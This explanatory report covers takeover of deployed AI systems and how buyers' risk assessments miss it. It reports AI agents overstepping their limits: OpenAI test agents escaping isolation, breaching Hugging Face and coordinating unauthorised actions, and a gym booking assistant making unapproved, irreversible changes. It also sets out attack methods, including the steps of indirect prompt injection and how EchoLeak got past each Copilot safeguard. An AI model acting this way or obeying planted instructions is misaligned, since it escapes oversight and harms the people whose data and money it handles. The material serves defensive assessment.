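# Attackers Taking Control of Deployed AI Systems, and How Supplier Risk Assessments Should Treat the Threat

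## AI systems, their suppliers and the two kinds of assessment

An artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of a model, which is a program that developers have trained on large amounts of data, and the instructions, data, tools, accounts and hosting that put it to work. Many organisations now buy AI systems for office tasks such as reading correspondence, searching records and drafting answers. Some systems can also change records or move money. A takeover occurs when an unauthorised party gains the power to direct what a deployed AI system does. The attacker can then use the access the organisation gave the system for unapproved purposes.

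The buyer is the organisation that procures the system and uses it (many laws use the word "deployer"). The supplier sells the system to the buyer or runs it for them. A sub-supplier is a company whose model, software or hosting the supplier's product depends on. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) counts an AI system as "third-party" if any part of its design, development or deployment happens outside the organisation that will deploy it. Almost every purchased system meets that definition.

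Buyers commonly examine a system in two ways before they rely on it. In a supplier security review, the buyer asks whether it can trust the supplier to protect the system. In an impact assessment, the buyer asks whom the system could harm, how, and what to do about it. Takeover falls within the scope of both assessments, which is partly why both can omit it.

### An invented example: the housing office

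In an invented case, a city housing office receives several hundred emails a week from tenants about repairs, rent and refunds, and buys an AI assistant to help. The assistant reads each email, looks up the tenant's case file and drafts a reply, which a caseworker checks and sends. When a tenant who is due a refund writes to report a change of bank, the assistant can also change the account that will receive the money. The supplier hosts the assistant, and another company provides the model. The assistant's intended purpose, which the office approved, is to answer tenants' emails and keep their refund details up to date.

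The assistant's permissions, meaning what its accounts and tools allow it to read, change or send, are as follows:

- It can read every message and attachment in the office's shared tenant mailbox.
- It can search and read every tenant's case file, including rent history and notes on health and family circumstances.
- It can save draft replies in the mailbox.
- It can change the bank account on a tenant's refund record, and no caseworker has to approve the change.

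The assistant cannot send an email, start a payment, alter the amount of a refund or edit a case file.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that handles procurement approvals. The guidance comes from ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, to reduce friction, the organisation gives the system broad access to finance software, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the system gains all of that access and can approve payments. Staff are slow to notice because the logs show the actions as those of a trusted system.

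The agencies' guidance covers agentic AI, which plans and acts towards a goal without continuous human intervention. The agencies advise organisations to use it only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A housing office that followed this advice strictly would not have let its system change bank accounts, and would have thought hard before giving it access to the case files. Offices grant such permissions anyway because they are useful.

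### The parts of the system and who controls them

An organisation that builds its own AI system can in principle inspect most of the parts. A buyer of a finished product controls some parts, shares others and never sees the rest. The table shows how the parts are usually divided.

| Part | What it is | In the housing office | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained program that turns input into output | A language model from the third company | The model's developer; the buyer may get to choose between models |
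| Standing instructions | Text that accompanies every task and sets the system's role and rules | Directions on tone, on which files to consult and on when to change bank details | The supplier, with some rules that the buyer adds through settings |
| Data | What the system reads in order to do its work | Tenants' emails and case files | The buyer, although outsiders write much of the content |
| Tools | Software functions through which the system looks things up or acts | Case-file search, draft saving, the bank-account update | The supplier builds them; the buyer connects them and switches them on |
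| Accounts | The identities under which the system acts, with their permissions | Logins to the mailbox, the case-file database and the refund records | The buyer grants them; the supplier often holds the credentials |
| Hosting | The computers and networks on which the system runs | Servers that the supplier rents from a cloud company | The supplier and its cloud company |

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a computer who is acting. Technical writers usually call the standing instructions a "system prompt". Some systems also keep a memory of earlier tasks, which counts as part of the data.

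The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project on AI security, divides the work in much the same way. When a customer buys AI as finished online software, the customer is responsible for usage policies, data classification, configuration and business rules. The provider designs the application, its safety systems and its connections to other software, and runs the model. In the framework's table, the customer's entry for the model itself is "N/A". CoSAI also warns that these customers have limited visibility into how the model behaves and depend on the provider's safety systems.

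The customer, however, controls the accounts an AI system uses. Microsoft, which sells AI services under several such arrangements, tells customers that they remain responsible for identity and access. The supplier of the housing office's assistant may have built the tool that updates bank details, but only the office could give the assistant an account with permission to use it on real refund records.

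That decision matters more than the choice of model. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that the privileges an organisation assigns to such a system "directly determine the level of risk". Suppose a second city buys the same assistant from the same supplier, with the same model and hosting, but lets it only read emails and draft replies. An attacker who took control of that assistant could not redirect refunds. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires the organisations that develop and operate an AI system to grant it only the permissions on other systems that its function needs, and to assess the risk of those permissions.

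### The supply chain behind the supplier

The housing office has one contract, with the supplier. The supplier relies on the model company and the cloud company, which rely on other companies in turn. Guidance on AI supply chains from ASD's ACSC (2025) lists what a vendor may have to source or manage: training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. A weakness in any of these can reach the buyer.

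Buyers often cannot see that far. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), identifies "grey zones" in which control is fragmented or unclear. One of them is the model that a company offers as an online service, as in the housing office's case. The customer can adopt it quickly but has little oversight of its training data, its behaviour or the infrastructure it runs on. At a workshop Plexal and GCSCC held on the subject, 78% of participants reported that their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. The supporting survey covered only 18 people from 13 organisations, so the figure does not represent organisations in general. But the participants were interested enough in AI supply chains to attend a workshop about them, and a typical city housing office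 probably sees less of its own supply chain than they do of theirs.

Official role names do not always distinguish a supplier from its customer, either. ETSI uses "system operator" both for an organisation that deploys an AI system within its own infrastructure and for a business that does this under contract for somebody else. The housing office and its supplier could therefore both be system operators of the same assistant. Each would then have the role's duties, and each might assume the other was carrying them out.

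### Threat, vulnerability, safeguard and risk

Security specialists use the words "threat", "vulnerability", "safeguard" and "risk" in fixed senses. Suppose a family keeps a spare key under the doormat. A burglar who tries houses in the street is a threat, and the key under the mat is a vulnerability. Giving the key to a neighbour instead is a safeguard. The risk depends on how likely a burglar is to come and find the key, and on how much the family would lose.

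Many organisations follow definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures or its controls that a threat source could exploit. Safeguards, also called controls, are protective measures. NIST defines risk as a measure that typically depends on how much harm an event would cause and how likely it is to happen.

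In the housing office, a thief who wants other people's refunds is a threat. The lack of human approval for bank account changes is a vulnerability. A rule requiring a caseworker to phone the tenant before a change takes effect would be a safeguard. The risk depends on how often someone is likely to try, how often the attempt would succeed and how much tenants would lose.

Confusing a vulnerability with a risk leads to poor decisions. A key under the mat of an empty shed is a vulnerability, but the risk is too small to justify paying a locksmith. A system with no known vulnerability can still carry a serious risk if its permissions are broad, because one undiscovered flaw would expose everything it can reach. Safeguards reduce risk but do not remove it, since the neighbour may lose the key and the caseworker may ring a number that the thief supplied. The risk that remains is called residual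 risk, and ETSI warns developers and operators to expect a higher level of it in AI systems.

### Who carries out the two assessments, and when

The buyer's security staff normally lead the supplier security review, often together with procurement managers. They examine how the supplier protects data, how it handles weaknesses and incidents, and which other companies it relies on. Much of the evidence comes from the supplier's answers to a questionnaire. ASD's ACSC advises buyers to raise security with vendors early, write the requirements into the contract and keep monitoring after it is signed. ETSI also requires a system operator to carry out due diligence on any external provider it chooses to work with.

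An impact assessment starts from the people the system will affect. The UK government's guide *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) describes it as a process for anticipating a system's wider effects, including those on equality, human rights and data protection. The organisation can do the assessment itself or bring in an outside auditor. The team that will run the service usually leads the work, with help from legal and data protection staff. If the system handles personal data, a narrower data protection impact assessment also applies.

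The guide places the impact assessment before procurement, when the buyer is still deciding what the system is for. In one of its examples, an organisation that wants a tool for writing job descriptions consults potential applicants before buying. The applicants point out that non-inclusive language could deter qualified people, so the organisation has a trained employee check every description before publication.

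Because the assessment is done early, the product that arrives may do more than the one the buyer assessed. The guide therefore tells buyers to check whether the supplier's system has functions that their original assessment did not cover. Suppose the housing office assessed an assistant that would read emails and draft replies, and the supplier then offered the bank-account update as a standard feature. Unless somebody reopened the impact assessment, it would describe a system with no access to refunds.

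### How takeover falls between them

A supplier can pass a careful security review and still sell a system that an outsider can misdirect. Reviewers examine the supplier's defences, but an attacker may bypass them by sending a housing office an email that its AI assistant treats as an instruction. The harm depends largely on the permissions the office gave the assistant, which a review of the supplier has no obvious place to consider.

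The impact assessors do look at the office's own use of the assistant, but they tend to take the intended purpose as given and ask what happens when the system carries it out badly. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, for instance, illustrates an impact assessment with off-putting language, a data protection assessment with software that infers emotions from applicants' faces, and a risk assessment with advertisements that fail to reach people over 40. These harms are worth finding, but none of them involves an attacker.

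Broader frameworks can reproduce the split. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) sorts risks into nine categories. "Security" covers events such as data poisoning, leakage and cyber-attacks, and assessors consider whether the AI system leaves the organisation more exposed. Harm to people's physical and mental well-being, unfair treatment, and financial loss to the organisation each have their own category. A stolen refund is a security event, but it also leaves a tenant unable to pay for food. A team that works through the list category by category can record the attack under security and never consider its effect on the tenant. To address this, the toolkit recommends a single risk team that includes security staff, lawyers, specialists in the service and users. This will help only if they discuss the same event together instead of completing their own categories separately.

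The concept of risk doesn't require this division, since NIST's definitions already include harm to individuals as well as harm to the organisation. The problem is deciding who should do which checks. Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and found no clear consensus on this when an outside company supplies the AI. They also found that government bodies often understood the technology less well than the companies selling it. They were studying national security, where customers have more expertise and bargaining power than a housing office, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller elsewhere.

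In the invented case, the security reviewer might record that the supplier stores its credentials safely. The impact assessor might record that the assistant will occasionally mistype an account number, and that a caseworker can correct the error when the tenant complains. Both entries could be accurate, but the office would still have no estimate of what would happen if somebody used the assistant to redirect fifty refunds in one night.

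## What counts as taking control of an AI system

Suppose a housing office uses an AI assistant to process refunds, and finds that fifty tenants' refunds went to a stranger's bank account overnight. A thief may have hidden instructions in an email that the assistant then followed, sent fifty forged requests in tenants' names, or broken into the refund database without using the assistant. Only the hidden instructions count as taking control of the assistant. The tenants lose the same money in all three cases, but the office would have to fix a different problem in each.

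### Three conditions

A takeover has occurred if three things are true at once:

- **The party is unauthorised.** Nobody entitled to run the system has allowed this person or organisation to give it this instruction.
- **The party can direct the system.** It can make the system pursue an aim that the party chose, and does more than slow it down, stop it or make it err.
- **The system acts with its owner's authority.** It uses accounts, data, tools or a public standing that its owner gave it.

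The owner is the organisation on whose behalf the system acts. For a purchased system, that is usually the buyer.

Whether a party is unauthorised depends on the instruction as well as the person. A tenant may ask the assistant about a repair but may not tell it to open a neighbour's file. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an AI agent that installs software updates and has broad access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, although the request comes from outside the privileged IT group. Even if the insider is free to use the agent, nobody has authorised them to order the deletion, so all three conditions hold. The agencies call this pattern the "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a trusted system to use its greater ones.

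Taking control of an AI system differs from deceiving it because the attacker gains the power to direct it. If a thief poses as a tenant and the office's assistant changes the tenant's bank account, the assistant is still following the office's rule that tenants may update their details. The thief's lie might have fooled a caseworker too. Better identity checks would stop that fraud, but they would do less against an email that tells the assistant to ignore the office's rules, because an assistant that carries out the checks itself might skip them.

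The assistant is worth attacking because it has its owner's authority. NHI Management Group's *Agent Hijacking*, an entry in an industry glossary, treats hijacking as narrower than account compromise, because the attacker exploits the agent's autonomous behaviour and delegated authority as well as its access. If a thief stole the assistant's password and used other software to log in to the refund records, the account would be compromised but the assistant itself would do nothing. The losses could be as large as those from a hijacking, so an assessment has to cover both, but a check on the assistant's behaviour would find only the hijacking.

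Published definitions often depend on the attacker's technique. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines agent hijacking as a type of prompt injection, where an attacker places malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has separate entries for hijacked goals, misused tools, and abused identities and privileges. One email that made the assistant redirect refunds could fall under several of these entries. Such lists help engineers find weaknesses, but a buyer needs a definition that covers every way of taking control, including ways nobody has listed yet.

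### Threats that resemble a takeover

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy, classifies attacks by whether the attacker wants to compromise a system's availability, the integrity of its output or the privacy of its data. For generative AI, it adds misuse as a fourth aim. It lists prompt injection under all four, so an investigator cannot infer the attacker's aim from the technique alone. An attacker can take control of a system to pursue any of these aims, but can also pursue each of them without taking control.

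Data theft is the most common source of confusion. Copying the housing office's case files from an unprotected backup is not a takeover, because the thief never directs the assistant. But a thief could steal the same data by getting the assistant to search the files and pass on their contents. That is a takeover, and securing the backup would not have prevented it.

Service disruption does not meet the second condition, because the attacker can stop the assistant from working but cannot choose what it does. For example, somebody could flood the tenant mailbox until the assistant stopped working, or send it inputs designed to exhaust its computing capacity.

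Some inputs cause an error without giving the attacker control. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that led vision software to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. The attacker causes a mistake, and may even choose which one, but the software is still reading road signs for its owner, though inaccurately. The boundary is thin, because an attacker who could produce any of a dozen chosen mistakes on demand would in practice be steering the car.

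Users also try to talk chatbots out of their rules, which is called jailbreaking. If the user only obtains text that the chatbot should have withheld, the third condition is not met, because the chatbot has not used its owner's authority over anybody else's data, money or accounts. Jailbreaking can meet that condition once the system has tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts experiments in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console, and across the experiments users could easily manipulate its decisions. Customers may haggle with any shop, so a bad bargain is just poor performance. But a customer who persuaded the system to follow their instructions on stock and prices would be directing how it used its owner's money.

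Misuse by an authorised customer is also different from takeover. A criminal who subscribes to an AI service and uses it to write fraudulent emails breaks the supplier's rules, but the system is still acting for its customer, with that customer's own accounts and authority. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, requesting evidence on how attackers exploit agents but not on the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. A buyer who classes takeover as misuse will probably look for an acceptable-use policy, which binds customers but has no effect on an intruder.

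### Degrees of takeover

A takeover may affect one sentence or an entire service. The table uses the housing office's assistant as an example to show a slight and a severe version of each of four features.

| Feature | Slight | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the system the attacker directs | One draft reply | Every task, through the standing instructions |
| How long it lasts | Until the assistant finishes one email | Until somebody discovers the change, perhaps weeks later |
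| Which permissions the attacker can use | Saving drafts | Reading every case file and changing bank accounts |
| Whether the owner can still intervene | A caseworker reads the draft before sending it | The office cannot see what the assistant is doing, or has to wait for the supplier to stop it |

These features vary independently. An attacker who directed the assistant for less than a minute could change fifty bank accounts, while one who directed its drafts for a month might achieve nothing if caseworkers read them carefully. NIST's evaluations included five attacker tasks. The mildest was to make the agent send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. The most elaborate was to make it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. Completing either task counts as a successful hijacking, so the number of hijackings is a poor measure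 of harm.

A minor takeover can also lead to a more serious one. Another of NIST's tasks had the agent download and run a malicious script, which could let the attacker launch a range of other attacks. The attacker might then no longer need the agent. Assessors should therefore grade a takeover by what it makes possible as well as by what the attacker did at first.

The owner's power to intervene depends on preparation. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a protective system for AI agents on supercomputers. The system has several levels of response. It can slow an agent down, withdraw its access to files, suspend its job, or end the job and cancel the agent's credentials. The housing office, which rents its assistant, has cruder options. It can disable the accounts it gave the assistant, but only if somebody knows which accounts those are and is at work when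 the attack happens.

### One email that changes one reply

Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to put a particular phone number in the next reply about rent, and the assistant does so only once. The stranger had no right to give the instruction and chose the result, and the reply carries the office's name. This meets all three conditions, so it is a takeover, though a very small one. If the email had merely garbled the draft, the second condition would not have been met. If a caseworker had spotted the number and deleted it, the takeover would still have occurred, but the office would have contained it.

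The finding is serious even though the event is trivial. An assessor who considers only the harm done by the false number will close the case quickly. It is more useful to ask what else someone could have made the assistant do by email. In the housing office, that includes changing a tenant's bank account, and no caseworker reads that change before it takes effect.

### The change to Grok's instructions

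For a few hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) mentions a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

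xAI said the change had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not name the person responsible, but its remedies suggest an insider, because they included safeguards to stop employees updating Grok without a review (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). Space Daily reported that xAI also promised to publish Grok's instructions and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

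If xAI's account is accurate, all three conditions hold. The employee had the technical means to change the instructions but no permission for this change. The change could affect any reply, and Grok delivered the message publicly as xAI's product. The takeover was broad and brief. It used only Grok's ability to post text, and xAI could reverse it.

We have only xAI's word that the first condition was met. If a manager with the right to approve the change had done so, the same change would have been an editorial decision, and users reading the replies could not have told the difference. Reviewers commonly ask how a supplier keeps intruders out, but Grok's case calls for different questions: which employees can alter the standing instructions, who must approve an alteration, and how soon customers would hear of an improper one. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident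 in February (The Decoder, 2025). After two such incidents in about three months, a customer would want evidence that the review process stops employees from making unauthorised changes.

### A supplier that alters the product

Suppose the housing office had declined the bank-account feature, but the supplier switched it on anyway in a routine update. The supplier can direct the assistant, and the assistant would act through the office's accounts. Whether this is a takeover depends on the first condition, and therefore mostly on the contract. The change is authorised if the contract lets the supplier add features as it sees fit, even though the office had declined this one. But if the contract requires the office's consent, the supplier had no right to give that instruction and has taken control of part of the office's system.

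The tenants face the same exposure whatever the supplier's motives, though many people would hesitate to call this a takeover because the supplier runs the assistant every day and may have meant well. The security reviewer should ask what the supplier may change without consent and how the office would find out. The impact assessors should ask which changes require them to reopen their assessment.

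A hidden backdoor, which is a behaviour somebody plants in a model to trigger later, is easier to judge. NIST lists models with intentionally placed backdoors as a separate category of risk for agents. No ordinary contract authorises a backdoor, so anyone who triggers one in the buyer's system meets the first condition, even if they work for the company that made the model.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

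Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had accessed a limited set of its internal datasets and several of its credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole campaign to an autonomous AI agent system that generated more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know who was behind the campaign and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

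Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, with some safeguards switched off, and the models had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that the agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them, exchanged messages through a shared internal service and took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

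The incident does not appear to meet the definition at either company. The first condition fails for OpenAI's agents because OpenAI set the test and no unauthorised person or organisation gave them another aim. OpenAI also had not deployed the model that drove most of the activity, which it kept for internal research. NIST has a category for such events, covering models that nobody has compromised but whose behaviour still threatens security. Hugging Face did suffer an intrusion, but it found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and nothing in its account suggests that the intruder directed an AI system that Hugging Face was running. On that evidence, the second condition fails, and the event at Hugging Face was a theft of data and credentials.

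OpenAI reports that its agents adopted goals from one another, which complicates the verdict on them. One agent had paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system when another sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If an AI agent can count as a "party", some of these agents were directing others without authorisation. This report reserves the word for people and organisations, because an assessor needs to be able to attribute an aim to somebody. Even so, a buyer whose system takes messages from other AI systems should find out whether it would obey orders in those messages.

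After the incident, a supplier that downloads models from Hugging Face should be able to tell buyers whether the intruder altered anything it uses. Buyers should also ask what the system could do if nobody seized it, as well as who might seize it. This question applies to much smaller systems too. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that an AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. A review confined to attackers would have missed this problem because no attacker was involved.

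OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this behaviour was. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, nine days after the agents had obtained their first working Hugging Face credentials.

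### The hijacked authorised agent

Users noticed the change to Grok because its replies were public and bizarre. A thief would avoid drawing attention, which is easy with an AI system that has valid accounts. Li and colleagues, who work at Texas Tech University and the chip company NVIDIA, call a system taken over in this way a "hijacked authorized agent". Login checks and permission limits don't stop it, because it has valid credentials and stays within its permissions.

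Li and colleagues explain why each of the usual controls fails on a supercomputer, and most of their reasoning carries over to the housing office:

- **Login checks** succeed, because the assistant is using its own account.
- **Permission checks** succeed, because the office allowed the assistant to open case files and change bank details.
- **Network monitoring** shows encrypted traffic to the model company, which is what the assistant sends all day. Tenants' data could leave in the same stream.
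- **Behaviour analysis**, which looks for departures from routine, finds an assistant reading emails and updating records.

According to one source, the defender's tools check "identity, but not intent". Staff in the procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC were slow to notice the attack for the same reason.

Li and colleagues propose writing down in advance what a task requires, such as which files, tools and network addresses it needs, and how much data. Software then compares the agent's actions with that list while it works. In their experiments, the system detected all four types of attack they had built, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tried. This is a strong result, but on a small set of attacks. Detection fell to 75% when they relied on the list alone. They reached 100% only by adding a search for known patterns of malicious instruction,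 which a new attack might not match.

The housing office would find such a list harder to write because changing a bank account is part of the assistant's job, whereas a supercomputer agent that opens another project's files has plainly left its task. Fifty changes in one night, all to the same account, would stand out if someone had set a limit or was counting. Two changes a night to different accounts would look like ordinary work, and the office might not learn of them until a tenant reported a missing refund.

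## Control through the content the system reads

An attacker can take over an AI system by writing something the system will read as it works, without breaking into any computer. Anyone who knows the housing office's email address can send text to its assistant. If the assistant follows that text as an instruction, the sender can make it do anything the office allows it to do. Security specialists have called this prompt injection since 2022.

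### How an email becomes an instruction

Suppose a stranger wants to redirect tenants' refunds. The attack would run like this:

1. The supplier writes the assistant's standing instructions.
2. The stranger sends an email to the tenant mailbox. Among ordinary sentences about a repair, it contains a request to move several tenants' refunds to a new account.
3. The assistant's software joins the standing instructions, the email and any relevant case files into one long text and passes it to the model.
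4. The model predicts what should come next, one fragment of text (a "token") at a time. Its output can include a request to use a tool, such as the bank-account update.
5. The software carries out that request through the assistant's own account, and the refund database accepts the change.

The problem arises at the third step. Developers can label the email as outside material, but the labels are more text in the same stream. Training makes a model more likely to follow them but does not guarantee that it will.

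This version of the attack is called "indirect" prompt injection because the stranger has no access to the assistant and instead leaves text where the assistant will read it. Web pages, shared documents, product reviews and comments in computer code can carry such text. Attackers often hide it from people, for example in tiny type. An attacker would hardly need to hide it from the housing office's staff, since nobody there reads an email before the assistant does.

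### The confused deputy

Programmers met a version of this problem long before language models existed. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, which had permission to write to a protected folder where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same folder. A user without permission to write to that folder asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

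The compiler was a "confused deputy", like the update agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider. The usual remedy is to check the requester's permissions as well as the program's. In Hardy's case, if the compiler had opened the output file with the user's own rights, the attempt would have failed.

That remedy is harder to apply to the housing office's assistant. The request to change a bank account reaches the database under the assistant's name, and the assistant's software cannot reliably identify which sentence in the combined text prompted it. As a result, a tenant's genuine request looks the same as one planted by a stranger.

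### The argument that nobody can fully remove the flaw

Many engineers compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a website asks for a surname and pastes the answer straight into a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and make the database reveal or alter its records. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately so the database never treats the surname as a command.

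The comparison is dangerous, according to David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published the article in December 2025. The argument runs as follows:

1. A database handles instructions and data differently. An instruction is something the database does, and data is something it stores or uses. Parameterised queries work because they enforce a distinction that is already there.
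2. A language model has no such distinction. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.
3. The usual defences are filters that detect attacks, training that teaches models to prefer their developers' instructions, and markings that show which text is data. Each of them lays the distinction over a technology that lacks it, so each lowers the chance of a successful attack without ruling one out.
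4. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure of the kind that SQL injection has. Organisations should treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limit what a confused one could do. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, they may have to do without the model for that task.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. NIST describes the same weakness in current agents, whose design generally requires combining trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. It is less clear that these premises rule out a complete cure. Models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, such as the difference between French and English, and further training might teach them to separate instructions from data almost perfectly.

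But "almost" matters more in security than in translation, because attackers look for inputs that nobody has tried. A parameterised query protects a database even against those, whereas the evidence for a trained habit covers only inputs that somebody has tried. David C also says only that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated, which is more careful than the headline version of the argument. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made much the same admission that December.

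Buyers should distrust any product whose seller promises to stop prompt injection, and prefer sellers who can explain how they reduce it. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

### Designs that separate outside text from decisions

One reply to the NCSC argument accepts that the model is confusable and puts the boundary somewhere else. In 2025 researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design in which conventional software around the model controls what outside text can influence. It works in four stages:

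1. The model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, before it reads any outside material.
2. Conventional software runs the plan step by step.
3. When a step needs a fact from an email or web page, a separate model with no tools extracts it, and the software records where the fact came from.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks those records against rules that the organisation has set. A rule might forbid sending a file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

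An instruction hidden in the email can still fool the model that extracts the fact, but it cannot add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which considers the design for business use, counts this as an advantage over filters because the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. The design also suits buyers because it doesn't require retraining the model or seeing inside it.

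The same paper finds weaknesses in CaMeL, which writes its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Some of Python's features make it difficult to prove in advance where information could flow, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* concludes that this rules out strong guarantees. Somebody also has to write the rules, and a rule that permits too much will let an attack through.

A larger limit is that some tasks require the system to act on what it reads. If a caseworker asked the housing office's assistant to summarise the day's repair emails, a CaMeL-style plan would contain no step that changes a bank account, so a planted request to change one would have no effect. But the office bought the assistant so that a tenant's email could trigger such a change. The email's content must determine whether the change happens and which account number is entered, so no design can completely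 isolate the decision from the email.

A design can still narrow the decision. David C recommends a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule the assistant could change only the record of the tenant whose email it was reading. A stranger would have to impersonate a tenant to change anything, and a thief who did so could rob only one tenant at a time. The rule applies Hardy's remedy before the text reaches the model.

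So the NCSC argument and the CaMeL design are mostly compatible, and David C cites CaMeL as an early example of the right approach. Separation can remove a whole class of attacks when a user can fix the steps of a task in advance, but the buyer still faces a good part of the risk when outsiders direct the work by design.

### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data by sending one email. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

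The attack, which the researchers called EchoLeak, did not require the employee to open the email or click on anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how it worked. The email appeared to cover many common office topics, so that Copilot would retrieve it when the employee asked an ordinary question about one of them. It contained instructions for Copilot to find the most sensitive information available and include it in the web address of an image. When Copilot displayed its answer, the employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

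Microsoft had put several safeguards in the way, and the researchers got past each of them:

- **A filter for malicious instructions** missed the email because the researchers had phrased it as advice to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
- **A link remover**, which was supposed to delete outside web addresses from Copilot's answers, failed to recognise some ways of writing them.
- **A list of approved image sites** included a Microsoft service that would pass the request on to another site.
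- **Source references**, which might have led the employee to the strange email, disappeared because the email told its reader never to mention it.

The first item on that list is the most difficult for anyone who relies on filters. Business email is full of instructions, and the same sentence can be a harmless request to a colleague in one email and an attack on an assistant in another. Ravia attributes the difficulty to a shortage of good examples for training filters. More examples would help, but they would not remove this ambiguity.

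EchoLeak could have exposed anything in the text Copilot was working from, including earlier conversations and retrieved documents. It meets all three conditions for a takeover, since an outsider chose the aim and Copilot pursued it with the employee's access. It has been reported only as a demonstration. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

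The finders gave conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, says that organisations could tag sensitive data or configure Copilot to ignore emails from outside. If the second account is right, cautious customers did have a defence, though it would have made the assistant less useful. The housing office would have no such option, because its assistant has to read emails from outsiders.

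Copilot leaked data without having any tool for sending it. The housing office's assistant can save drafts but not send them, and it could still leak data if the mailbox loads images automatically. A caseworker who opened a draft could then release whatever the assistant had written into an image address. An assessor therefore needs to ask about every way the system's output can reach the internet.

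### Antigravity: a web page that collected credentials

Antigravity is a Google program for writing software, in which an AI agent built on Google's Gemini model reads and edits the user's code, runs commands and can operate a web browser. In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor showed that a web page could make this agent act against its user. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a user who asks for help connecting software to an Oracle product and gives the agent the address of an online guide. PromptArmor had hidden instructions in one-point type halfway down the guide, telling the agent to gather code and credentials and submit them to what the text presented as a helpful tool.

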